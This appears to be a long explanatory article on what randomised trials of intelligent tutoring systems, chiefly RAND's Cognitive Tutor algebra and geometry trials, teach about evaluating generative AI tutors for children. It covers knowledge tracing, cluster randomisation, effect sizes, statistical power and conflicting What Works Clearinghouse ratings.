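# What randomised trials of intelligent tutoring systems teach about testing AI tutors for children

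## How tutoring software works and what a school trial measures

An intelligent tutoring system is software that takes a student through problems one step at a time. It checks each step as the student enters it, offers prewritten hints, and chooses the next problem based on a running estimate of what the student knows. Researchers built early versions in the 1970s and 1980s, and from the 1990s on US schools used several of them in ordinary lessons, mostly in mathematics. Researchers then tested some of these products in randomised trials, which assign the product by chance so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to it. Since late 2022 schools have also had to deal with generative AI tutors, which answer students in free conversation. These run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A trial can at least partly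 answer whether they help children learn, and the long record of trials of the older software shows how such trials go right and wrong.

School systems have had to make decisions about AI before the evidence is settled. On 2 September 2026 New York City, the largest US district, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of enrolment, and allows five limited pilots in high schools, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Later that day Los Angeles, the second-largest district, suspended generative AI on district devices for one year for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Both districts had previously banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and had begun to relax those bans within months,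 as Mills Rodrigo (2026) pointed out in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

Miami-Dade, the third-largest district, by contrast began giving Google's Gemini chatbot to more than 105,000 high school students in 2025. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025) reports that staff spent months assessing nearly a dozen tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness. Some staff posed as teenage hackers to see whether they could provoke racist or violent replies. Such checks help a district predict what a chatbot is likely to write, but they don't measure whether the students who use it know more by the end of the school year.

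Hardly anyone could have told Miami or New York that. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that, apart from company-sponsored research, he had "yet to see a study" showing a benefit in elementary and middle school. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a review that found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies, none of which tested a student-facing AI tool in a US school. The lack of studies is not evidence of either harm or benefit, so the moratorium and the rollout are both bets. It isn't clear that New York's year of waiting will settle much. The city is preparing what Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the high school pilots, and an advisory coalition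 is to report in April 2027. Meanwhile, the city's approval process for software covers data privacy and security but not yet whether a product teaches effectively.

### How an intelligent tutoring system follows a student

The algebra tutor PAT, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built with Pittsburgh teachers in the early 1990s, is a clear example of the older design. *Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes one of its problems. A company rents out trucks for a fixed charge of $585 plus 13 cents a mile, and the student must work out how far a budget of $1,000 will go. The screen has a table to fill in, a graph to draw and a tool for solving equations. Most students take 20 to 30 minutes on a problem like this, which involves dozens of small actions, such as labelling a column, choosing a unit, writing the expression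 0.13 × distance + 585 and setting it equal to 1,000.

The software holds a model of how students solve such problems, which its designers wrote as a large set of if-then rules. Most of the rules generate correct steps. Others, called buggy rules, generate common mistakes, such as swapping the x and y coordinates or mixing up the dependent and independent variables. Each time the student enters something, the program looks for a rule that would have produced it. If a correct rule fits, the program displays no message. If a buggy rule fits, it displays a message about that particular mistake. If no rule fits, the entry only changes appearance (a wrongly plotted point turns grey, for instance), and the student has to find the error. Designers call this procedure model tracing.

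The same rules can generate a sensible next step from wherever the student has got to, so the program can also give increasingly specific hints on request. In the truck problem, the first hint points out that the cost depends on the distance and that the question gives the cost. The second introduces the algebraic relationship, and later hints describe the equation in more and more detail. A student who keeps clicking can therefore get very close to a solution without much thought. However, the number of hints is limited, so a teacher with enough time could read them all before a child did.

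Koedinger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a tutor for the programming language LISP, in which students who got the most delayed feedback took three times as long to reach the same level as students who got immediate feedback.

Model tracing operates within a problem. To choose the next one, the software needs an estimate of what the student has learned so far, and the usual way to get it is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed for these tutors. It treats each skill as something the student either knows or does not know, and it uses four numbers per skill. The prior, P, is the probability that the student already knows the skill. The slip rate is the chance that a student who knows it gets the step wrong anyway. The guess rate is the chance that a student who does not know it gets the step right. Finally, the learning rate is the chance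 that a student who did not know the skill acquires it by practising this step. After a correct answer the program first revises its estimate in the light of the evidence:

P(known, given a correct answer) = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

It then allows for the possibility that the student has just learned the skill:

new P = P(known, given the answer) + [1 − P(known, given the answer)] × learning rate

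Suppose the prior is 0.40, the slip rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15. A correct answer could come from a student who knows the skill and does not slip (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or from one who does not know it and guesses correctly (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). A correct answer therefore raises the estimate that the student knows the skill from 0.40 to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.94, and the learning step raises it to just over 0.95, a common threshold for mastery. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.08, and the learning step would have raised it to only 0.22.

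In mastery learning, a student moves on only after showing command of the current skill, and the threshold determines when that happens. With these numbers, two correct answers in a row are enough, but the student would need more if the guess rate were higher.

The software's estimate is only as accurate as the guess rate it assumes, so it would be a mistake to use it as a trial's measure of learning. Suppose a student can get each answer from a friend or a chatbot, so that the real chance of a correct answer without the skill is 0.80. The same correct answer then justifies an estimate of 0.43, but software that still assumes 0.20 shows 0.75. This is one reason trials rely on an unassisted test, which students take without the tutor or any other AI.

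Schools also do not always use the software as its designers intended. In the 1993–94 school year, mastery learning, which many people would have considered central to PAT, was mostly switched off. The program still used its estimates of each student's skills to choose problems within a lesson, but each lesson lasted three or four class periods and then everyone advanced, whether or not they had mastered it. This was because teachers were unsure how to run a class in which every student was at a different point, and the researchers wanted more data on how to divide algebra into skills.

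### What a generative AI tutor does differently

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing tutoring systems as essentially "interactive and adaptive problem sets". A generative AI tutor doesn't have to follow a set of problems, and it has no model of correct and mistaken steps unless a developer adds one. It composes each reply from the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. A student can therefore ask why a method works, explain a half-formed idea in plain words, or ask for the same explanation again with a football example. Some older systems, most famously AutoTutor, could also hold a conversation, but they were expensive to write and their range was narrow.

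Generative tutors don't follow a script that can be checked in advance. Vanacore and colleagues recount that when human experts reviewed hints from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, they rejected between 25% and 47% of them, depending on the topic. A later group had GPT-4 check its own hints and found 14% to be inaccurate or wrong for the grade level. Those models are several generations old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so these rates no longer apply. But a generative tutor can still make an error in one conversation that never occurs in another, whereas an error in an older tutor's code affected every student who reached that step and a programmer could fix it once for all of them.

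Giving away the answer is probably the bigger worry for learning. In *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026), Google DeepMind's Kevin McKee says the company by default trains its models to do the work for the user, whereas students need to do the work themselves to learn. Google's remedy is a mode called Guided Learning, which walks students through a lesson instead of completing the task, and the company is making it the default in Google Classroom. Gemini did something similar in the Miami demonstrations a year earlier, when an administrator asked for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and it offered to help structure one. A demonstration in front of school principals cannot establish how well Gemini would keep to this approach with a fifteen-year-old determined to get the answer.

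Unlike PAT, which offered only algebra, a chatbot lets a student change the subject to anything, from a president's speeches to a quarrel at home. Some of those conversations may do good or harm that an algebra test would not detect.

Real products can be hard to classify as one kind of tutor or the other. Edia, one of the tools in New York's high school pilots, offers step-by-step coaching in mathematics for no more than 20 minutes a week, and the mayor insisted that none of the five pilot programs is a chatbot. Vanacore and colleagues want developers to keep knowledge tracing and build conversation on top of it. Either way, two students using the same product may receive quite different teaching, so trial planners can learn less than they used to about that teaching from a description of the product.

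### Why chance has to decide

PAT's first evaluation shows what can go wrong without random assignment. In 1993–94, 470 students in 20 Pittsburgh classes used the tutor for about 25 of their 180 class periods and followed a new algebra curriculum. A matched comparison group of 120 students in five classes followed a traditional one. The PAT students scored 15% higher on standardised tests and 100% higher on tests of what the new curriculum emphasised. The evaluation tested the curriculum and the software together, as Koedinger and colleagues acknowledged, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't assign classes to groups at random, and we can't tell from the scores whether the reported advantage is too small or too large. The comparison students seem, if anything, to have been somewhat better prepared, which would make it too small, but the keenest teachers may have taken on the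 new programme, which would make it too large.

Studies that compare users of current AI tools with non-users have the same problem. In New York, high schools apply to join a pilot. In Florida, the Board of Education approved a rule in September 2026 that requires parents to opt in before a child uses an AI instructional tool directly (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). Families who opt in surely differ from families who do not, including in ways that affect test scores.

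Researchers can reduce the problem by matching each user with a non-user who had similar scores beforehand. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) announces a set of such studies, which the US tutoring organisation commissioned and which followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states. Matching accounts only for what the researchers measured. Random assignment also balances factors such as a parent's enthusiasm or a teacher's energy, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. Florida's rule doesn't have to prevent random assignment. Researchers could ask the parents first and randomly assign only the children whose parents agree. The Florida Department of Education's text for the rule also calls for a comparable tool without AI for the others, and researchers could use that tool as the comparison.

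Researchers can randomise individual students, but in schools they often use cluster randomisation, which assigns whole schools, grades or classes. A teacher can hardly run two curricula in one room, and students with the tutor will show it to their friends without it. Cluster randomisation makes a trial less precise because students in the same school resemble each other, so the hundredth student adds much less information than the first. When whole schools are assigned, the effective sample size is the number of students divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 schools of 100 students each and a ρ of 0.15, a plausible value for US test scores, the divisor is 15.85, so a trial with 10,000 students is about as precise as one with 630 students randomised individually. Adjusting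 for earlier test scores recovers much of the lost precision, but not all of it.

### Compared with what, and for whom

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends partly on what the comparison group does. Students in that group usually keep the teaching and software they would have had anyway, an arrangement known as business as usual. In the 1990s that mostly meant a textbook, but now it often includes AI. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited by Barnard and colleagues, 54% of middle and high school students reported using AI for school. If students already use a chatbot at home, a trial of a new AI tutor would measure its advantage over that chatbot. The same tutor could therefore look better in a district where students have little access to AI than in one where everyone has Gemini.

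The standard result is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned the product, whether or not students use it. If half of the assigned students never log in and the other half gain 0.20 standard deviations, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.10. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and dropping the students who never logged in would undo that, since they are unlikely to be a random half. The diluted figure is also more useful to a school board, because a district that buys licences will have students who ignore them too. Researchers can also estimate the treatment-on-the-treated effect, which is the gain for students who took part because of their assignment, but this requires further assumptions.

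A trial's results also depend on how much help the schools had. An efficacy trial tests a product under favourable conditions, often with the developers there to train teachers and fix problems. An effectiveness trial tests it under the conditions in which schools would ordinarily use it. PAT's early evaluation was closer to an efficacy trial, since local teachers wrote the curriculum and researchers were in close contact with the classrooms. The later trial of its successor, Cognitive Tutor, in 147 schools was an effectiveness trial. Effects tend to be larger in efficacy trials, so a district that adopts a product because of one is likely to see smaller effects than the trial reported.

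### How large is a large effect?

Tests use different scales, so researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a state test is 50 points and the tutor group scores 10 points higher, the effect size is 0.20 SD. (PAT's 15% is not an effect size in this sense, and nobody can convert it into one without knowing the spread of the scores.)

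Effect sizes are easier to picture as percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.20 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, an effect of 0.10 SD to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.05 SD to about the 52nd. The shift is smaller away from the middle, where fewer students have similar scores, so an effect of 0.20 SD moves a student at the 10th percentile only to about the 14th.

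Every estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the example with 100 schools, the interval extends about 0.16 SD to either side of the estimate. If the tutor group came out 0.10 SD ahead, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.26. Because this interval includes zero, researchers could not distinguish the effect from no effect, which is called a null result. But the interval also includes a loss and a substantial gain, so it would be wrong to conclude that the tutor "does not work". With 10,000 students assigned one by one, the interval would have run from about 0.06 to 0.14, which excludes zero and would be clear evidence of a benefit.

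Whether a gain of that size is worth having depends on what it is compared with. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many readers still apply his labels to schools. He offered them as a rough guide for behavioural science in general, where a short experiment with a purpose-made test can easily produce an effect of 0.5 SD. School programmes rarely produce effects that large on standardised tests. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020), the education economist Matthew Kraft collected results from 747 randomised trials of education programmes and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. He suggested treating effects under 0.05 as small, 0.05 to 0.20 as medium, and 0.20 or more as large. He also suggested weighing the effect against the cost per student, since a cheap programme with a small effect can be a better buy than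 an expensive one with a medium effect.

The meaning of an effect size also depends on the students' age. In *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2008), Carolyn Hill and colleagues calculated how much US students ordinarily gain in a year on national tests. In mathematics, the gain was about 1.0 SD between first and second grade but only about 0.25 SD between ninth and tenth. An effect of 0.20 SD is therefore a fifth of a normal year's growth for a seven-year-old and most of a year's growth for a fifteen-year-old, although the tutor moves both past the same number of classmates. The imaginary trial in 100 schools, with its margin of 0.16 SD, would fail to detect most of the effects that count as medium on Kraft's scale.

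## The Cognitive Tutor algebra trial in 147 schools

PAT, the Pittsburgh algebra tutor, grew into a commercial product called Cognitive Tutor, which Carnegie Learning sold to schools along with its own textbooks. In 2007 the US Department of Education gave RAND $5,999,950, or about $41,000 for each school that took part, to test whether the algebra course worked in ordinary schools. The grant ran until 2013, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. John Pane, Beth Ann Griffin, Daniel McCaffrey and Rita Karam published the main results in 2014.

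### How RAND set up the trial

RAND ran two parallel experiments, one in 73 high schools and one in 74 middle schools. The schools were in 52 districts in Alabama (middle schools only), Connecticut, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas. Sales and Pane (2017) explain in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* that the researchers first matched similar schools within each state into pairs or triples. In the spring before the first school year, they randomly chose which schools in each group would switch to Cognitive Tutor. The others kept their existing algebra course, usually a textbook from Prentice Hall, Glencoe or McDougal Littell.

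Each school took part for two years, with a different cohort taking algebra each year, so almost every student had the course for one year. Most of the high school students were in ninth grade, and nearly all of the middle school students were in eighth.

The course called for three days a week of classroom lessons, with a lot of group work, and two days a week on the software. Teachers had three days of training before the school year and a fourth during it, when trainers watched lessons and offered advice. A school that bought the course outside the trial would have had the same training. Sales, Prihar and colleagues, in *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, stress that RAND added no oversight or support of its own, which made this an effectiveness trial.

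Students took a test of algebra readiness at the start of the year and a 32-question multiple-choice algebra test at the end. The testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill wrote both tests, so Carnegie Learning could not tailor the questions to its software. Nine of the 32 questions covered functions and graphs, five covered graphing linear equations, four covered geometry, and the rest covered equations, inequalities and algebraic expressions.

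Published counts of the students vary a lot. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018) reports nearly 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students. A later federal review of the high school results counted only 11,066, because it left out students whose missing data RAND had filled in statistically.

### What happened in each year

In the first year students in the Cognitive Tutor schools did no better than the others. In the second year the high school students with the tutor finished about a fifth of a standard deviation ahead. Sales and Pane give margins of error, rounded to one decimal place, from which these approximate 95% confidence intervals follow:

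| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 SD (−0.30 to 0.10) | 0.22 SD (0.02 to 0.42) |
| Middle schools | −0.03 SD (−0.23 to 0.17) | 0.19 SD (−0.11 to 0.49) |

Only the second-year interval for high schools excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. A true effect of 0.02 SD, which would hardly justify a new curriculum, fits that result about as well as a true effect of 0.42 SD. The first-year result for high schools is null, but a true gain above 0.10 SD would fit it poorly. The effect in high schools does seem to have changed between the two years. Sales and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they analysed the answers to individual questions.

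Some of the second-year teachers were new to Cognitive Tutor, and RAND found no difference in results between them and those who had taught it the year before, as the education technology researcher Reich (2013) pointed out in *The Headlines Versus The Study in Blended Algebra Program*. This counts against the simplest explanation for the better second-year results, which is that teachers needed a year to get used to the course. EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013) reports that the researchers suggested this explanation. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and schools may have sorted out their computer labs and timetables in ways that helped new and experienced teachers alike.

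The total score also hides differences between questions. In the first year, high school students with the tutor did clearly worse on several questions about manipulating algebraic expressions. Those losses disappeared in the second year, when the tutor group did better on questions about the graphs of functions. Sales and colleagues estimate that, for a student with an even chance of answering each question correctly, the average second-year advantage was about three percentage points per question, or roughly one more correct answer out of 32.

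The publisher described the same result as a doubling of learning. Reich traced the claim to the typical student's gain of only about 0.21 SD between the fall and spring tests, which an extra 0.21 SD would double. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to only one of the four results, at an age when students' scores rise slowly anyway. Carnegie Learning still advertises that its approach "nearly doubled growth" in the second year, without mentioning the first. The news site K-12 Dive reported an 8% jump in test scores after one year. The improvement was actually from the 50th percentile to the 58th, and it came in the second year.

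### Why 73 high schools were barely enough

Before a trial begins, researchers usually work out its minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that it would have a good chance of detecting. By convention, a good chance means 80%, which statisticians call the trial's power, and detecting an effect means getting a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level. If half of the schools go into each group, the formula is

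MDE = 2.8 × √{(4 ÷ J) × [ρ × (1 − S) + (1 − ρ) × (1 − W) ÷ n]}

Here J is the number of schools, n is the number of students tested per school, and ρ is again the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Students' earlier scores explain a proportion S of that between-school variation and a proportion W of the variation within schools. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

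The high schools had about 75 tested students each per year. Suppose that ρ is 0.15. Without earlier scores, S and W are both zero, so the square bracket is 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 75 = 0.161 and the MDE is 0.26 SD. If earlier scores explain 70% of the variation between schools and 40% of the variation within them, the bracket shrinks to 0.045 + 0.51 ÷ 75 = 0.052 and the MDE falls to 0.15 SD. On these assumptions, RAND would have needed about 126 schools to detect an effect of 0.20 SD without earlier scores, but only about 41 with them, and a short test in September could provide those scores.

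Testing more students in the same schools barely lowers the minimum detectable effect (MDE). Without earlier scores, doubling the number tested per school would leave the MDE at 0.26 SD. A trial with only 20 schools of this size would have an MDE of about 0.5 SD, five times the median effect in Kraft's collection of trials.

Matching schools before assigning them also helps, provided researchers match on characteristics that predict scores, but it complicates the analysis. *A General Framework for Design-Based Treatment Effect Estimation in Paired Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (Mann, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2024) compares four common ways of calculating the average effect per student in a paired trial, before any adjustment for earlier scores. All four give the same estimate if the schools in each pair have the same number of students, but their estimates can differ if a large school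 is paired with a small one.

RAND had both matching and a pretest, yet its results were much less precise than the second calculation predicted. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of an estimate. A margin of 0.2 SD therefore implies a standard error of about 0.10. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives an MDE of about 0.28 SD, nearly twice the calculated 0.15. Part of the reason may be that the formula ignores variation in the effect between schools and differences between teachers. RAND's analysis allowed for both, which is more realistic but widens the intervals.

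With a standard error of 0.10, the high school experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.20 SD in either year. It would have needed about 143 high schools, roughly twice as many as it had, to reach 80% power. Low power also tends to inflate statistically significant estimates, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. If the true effect were 0.20 SD, the significant estimates across many repetitions of the experiment would overstate it by almost 40% on average. The second-year estimate of 0.22 SD may well be somewhat too high for this reason.

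Pane suggested to EdSurge that the smaller number of students could have affected the middle school results. On the assumptions above, this can't be the main reason for the wider second-year interval. The middle schools had about 40 tested students each per year, and using 40 students and 74 schools in the formula raises the MDE only from 0.15 to 0.16 SD. A more likely reason is that middle schools differ more from one another. Some may put most eighth graders into algebra and others only their strongest, which would make ρ larger.

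### The groups were unequal at the start

Despite random assignment, high school students assigned to Cognitive Tutor scored about 0.12 SD below the comparison students on the pretest, and in the middle schools the gap was about 0.33 SD. Without an adjustment for these gaps, the course would have looked less effective than it was.

Reich compared the first-year results before and after adjusting for the pretest and other student characteristics. In high schools, the tutor group finished 0.19 SD behind the control group before adjustment and 0.10 SD behind after it. In middle schools, adjustment reduced the deficit from 0.20 SD to almost nothing.

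The adjustment estimates how far apart the groups would have finished if the course had made no difference. Suppose that students who start 1 SD apart usually finish 0.7 SD apart. A gap of 0.12 SD in September would then shrink to about 0.08 SD by spring. Subtracting that from the high schools' deficit of 0.19 SD leaves a deficit of 0.11 SD, close to RAND's adjusted figure. The same calculation turns the middle schools' deficit of 0.20 SD into a small gain of 0.03 SD.

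Another approach that seems reasonable is to subtract each group's starting score from its final score and compare the gains. If the two tests are on comparable scales, the middle schools with the tutor would be 0.13 SD ahead. So an analyst could find a loss of 0.20 SD, no effect or a gain of 0.13 SD for the same students, depending on how they handled the pretest. Xiao, Higgins and Kasim (2017), in *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox*, found similar sensitivity in 50 effect estimates from 34 large education programmes. When groups differed substantially at the start, adjustment changed the size of the estimated effect and sometimes its direction.

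Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the method of analysis before seeing the results. Adjusting for the pretest is normally better than comparing gains, because it doesn't assume that a starting gap persists in full. Like matching, though, it accounts only for differences the researchers measured.

The gap could also have come from how schools enrolled students. RAND assigned the schools in spring and tested the students months later, after schools had decided who would take algebra. A school that knew it was getting tutoring software could have enrolled different students because of it, which would undermine the randomisation in a way that a chance imbalance would not. RAND looked into this and concluded that the gaps were due to chance. That is easier to accept for the high schools than for the middle schools. With 74 middle schools and a ρ of 0.15, a difference of 0.33 SD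 is more than three standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. The difference would be much less surprising if middle schools vary widely in whom they admit to algebra, but either way the middle school estimates are less trustworthy than the high school ones.

The second-year high school result seems to depend less on the adjustment. In a later analysis of 43 high schools with sufficiently complete software records, Sales and Pane found a second-year pretest gap of only 0.05 SD.

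### One trial, several official ratings

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) rates the quality and results of education studies. A study can meet WWC standards without reservations, meet them with reservations, or fail to meet them. The WWC's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), which covers all the research on the product, rated the high school experiment as meeting standards with reservations. The reviewers withheld the top rating because students had enrolled after the random assignment and RAND had drawn conclusions about students as well as classrooms. They left out the middle schools because RAND could not show that the two groups were equivalent at the start. The WWC's rules at the time allowed researchers to adjust for starting gaps of up to 0.25 SD, and the middle school gap was 0.33 SD.

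The reviewers also decided that the second-year gain in high schools was not statistically significant, although they accepted RAND's estimate of 0.21 SD and its p-value of .04. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the product has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05, so a product with no effect has a 5% chance of a significant result in a single test. With two independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. With four, one for each year and school level, it is about 19%.

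The WWC corrects for this by using a stricter threshold when a study reports several results on the same subject. With two results, the smaller p-value has to be below .025 unless the larger one is below .05. The first-year p-value was .46, so the .025 threshold applied, and the other p-value, .04, did not meet it.

A fair objection is that the researchers had expected the second year to go better and analysed the cohorts separately for that reason, so they did not search their data for a flattering result. But Carnegie Learning would presumably have advertised a good first year just as happily. The size of the combined effect probably matters more than the argument over the threshold. The WWC averaged the two years and got 0.08 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

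Evidence for ESSA's *Carnegie Learning High School Math Solution Algebra I* shows how much the choice of rule can affect a rating. The website, which rates school programmes against the evidence standards in federal education law, puts the course in its highest category, "Strong", because of the second cohort's gain of 0.21 SD. The same page gives an effect of 0.07 SD for both cohorts together and 0.04 SD across three studies of the course. A district official who looked only at the two ratings would find "Strong" on one website and no significant effect on the other, for the same students and test.

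Even the WWC's own ratings conflict. They are spread over several web pages with nearly identical titles. What Works Clearinghouse's *Addendum to effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016) includes an earlier review from October 2015, and What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale [High school]* (2016) contains one that reviewers carried out for a grant competition. Together with the later entries they give this record:

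| Date shown | Purpose of the review | Schools | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Department performance measure | High | With reservations |
| June 2016 | Report on Cognitive Tutor | High | With reservations |
| June 2016 | Report on Cognitive Tutor | Middle | Does not meet standards |
| September 2016 | Grant competition | High | Without reservations |
| December 2025 | Review of a single study | Not specified | Does not meet standards |
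| May 2026 | Report on Cognitive Tutor | High | Without reservations |
| May 2026 | Grant competition | Middle | Without reservations |

Some of the latest dates probably do not mark new reviews. In September 2025 the high school entry, What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2016), was still dated June 2016 and rated "with reservations". The current version, What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), is dated May 2026 and rated "without reservations". It is still part of the report on Cognitive Tutor, with the same description of the trial and the same group averages. This looks more like a database update than a fresh analysis, but changing the date alone would not have changed the rating, and the WWC gives no reason for the new rating.

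One possible reason is the treatment of students who enrolled late. A reviewer who took the trial as evidence about whole schools would have had no reason to lower the rating because of these students. That might also explain the higher rating of September 2016, but it would not explain how the middle school experiment could fail in one entry and get the top rating in another on the same page.

Throughout these changes, no WWC review that lists results for the trial has found a significant effect in either year. The high school entry gives the second cohort's period as "2 Years", which is how long the schools had used the course, but the students had used it for only one year.

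### Software, textbook and teaching came together

The schools that switched to Cognitive Tutor got new software, a new textbook and training, and spent two of five weekly lessons on computers. According to K-12 Dive, their teachers also reported more group work and other progressive practices than the comparison teachers did. As in PAT's first evaluation, the results reflect all of these changes together. The software might have helped in the first year while the unfamiliar textbook lessons did harm, or the other way round.

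*Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) explains that RAND chose this design to estimate the effect of adopting the whole curriculum across a school. That estimate is what a district needs if it is considering buying the whole curriculum, but it is much less useful for judging whether tutoring software works in general. Pane told Education Week (2014) that generalising from this result to other courses that mix software and classroom teaching would be "a risky move".

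Researchers can look for clues about which parts mattered in the software's records of what students did, but students and teachers chose how to use the program, so its use was not randomly assigned. A direct test would give a third group of schools the textbook and the training without the software, but it would be very expensive. If the software accounted for half of a total effect of 0.20 SD, researchers would have to detect a difference of 0.10 SD between schools with the software and schools without it. At the precision RAND achieved, that comparison alone would require about 570 high schools.

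A district that added an AI tutor to its existing course would avoid part of this problem, because both groups would keep the same textbook. But teachers would still rearrange their lessons around the tutor, and the tutor's measured effect would include the effect of those changes.

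## Other US school trials, including null and negative results

Before the algebra trial, RAND tested another Carnegie Learning course, Cognitive Tutor Geometry, and students did worse with the tutor than without it. Like the algebra course, it set aside 40% of class time for the software. The trial ran in eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, between 2005 and 2008. The federal grant was about $1.26 million, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Experimental Field Study of Cognitive Tutor Geometry Curriculum*. John Pane and four colleagues published the result in 2010.

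### A loss in geometry

In each school, two teachers taught geometry at the same time, in two periods of the day. One of them, chosen at random, taught the tutor course in the earlier period, and they swapped courses for the later one, so a strong or weak teacher affected both groups. Students were also assigned at random to one of the two classes. Two schools took part for three years, three for two years and three for one, which gave 30 classes with the tutor and 30 without.

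At the end of the year the students took the district's geometry final, which had 30 multiple-choice questions and 11 longer ones. What Works Clearinghouse's *An Experiment to Evaluate the Efficacy of Cognitive Tutor Geometry* (2016) reports that students with the tutor averaged 17.01 points out of 50 and the others 18.79. The effect was statistically significant (−0.19 SD, p = .03) and would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 42nd.

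A p-value also gives a rough confidence interval. A p-value of .03 means the estimate is 2.17 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.19 ÷ 2.17, or about 0.09. The 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to −0.02 SD, so the true loss could have been anywhere from trivial to almost twice the estimate.

There is reason to doubt that the district's exam favoured its usual course. Carnegie Learning itself judged that its course thoroughly covered 80% of the multiple-choice questions, as the What Works Clearinghouse noted, and missed only 3%. The district had also drawn up a schedule to get the tutor classes through the required material.

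Attrition, the loss of students between assignment and the final test, is a more serious weakness. The WWC judged it high and withheld its top rating, but accepted the trial because the remaining students in the two groups had been similar at the start. The WWC's figures cover 669 students, or about 11 per class. They exclude students who never attended, joined after school had started or had no final exam score. RAND had planned for about 2,000 students, but the attrition rate can't be calculated from that number because it was only a target.

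Attrition distorts a result when the two groups lose different kinds of students. Suppose the comparison classes had lost 50 more weak students than the tutor classes, and each would have scored about 5 points. Adding them back would lower the comparison average to about 17.0, so even this small imbalance would remove the whole difference. There is no sign of such a loss, since the final groups were almost equal in size (329 with the tutor and 340 without).

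### Why the geometry students may have learned less

RAND's researchers visited each teacher three times a year and watched both of the teacher's classes. *Implementation Study Results of an Efficacy Trial of the Cognitive Tutor Geometry* (Ikemoto, Steele and colleagues, 2012) reports that most teachers gave the software the intended 40% of class time and regularly used the workbooks. They had much more trouble with the teaching style Carnegie Learning wanted, in which students would work together in 80% of classroom lessons, present their solutions to the class and ask each other for help before turning to the teacher.

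In one lesson that the researchers considered typical, the teacher gave each group two cards, and a group had to hand over a card to ask her a question. The students took about ten minutes to move into their groups, and many then chatted or stared into space.

The tutor course set long word problems about realistic situations, while the usual course set simpler exercises that gradually got harder. Many of the students were weak in mathematics. They averaged 8.3 on a 25-question multiple-choice algebra test at the start, when guessing would give about 6 if each question had four options. When they got stuck on a word problem, they tended to wait for the teacher. Teachers often stopped the group work to explain the problems to everyone, and a typical tutor lesson covered only about half the planned activities.

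This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the loss itself. The researchers randomised who took the tutor course but not how well teachers ran group work, and they developed some of their hypotheses after seeing preliminary test results. Classes whose teachers used more of the recommended practices scored higher, by 0.43 SD for each point on a six-point scale (p = .06). But the relationship was the same in both courses, and it may be easier to teach this way in a class that is already doing well.

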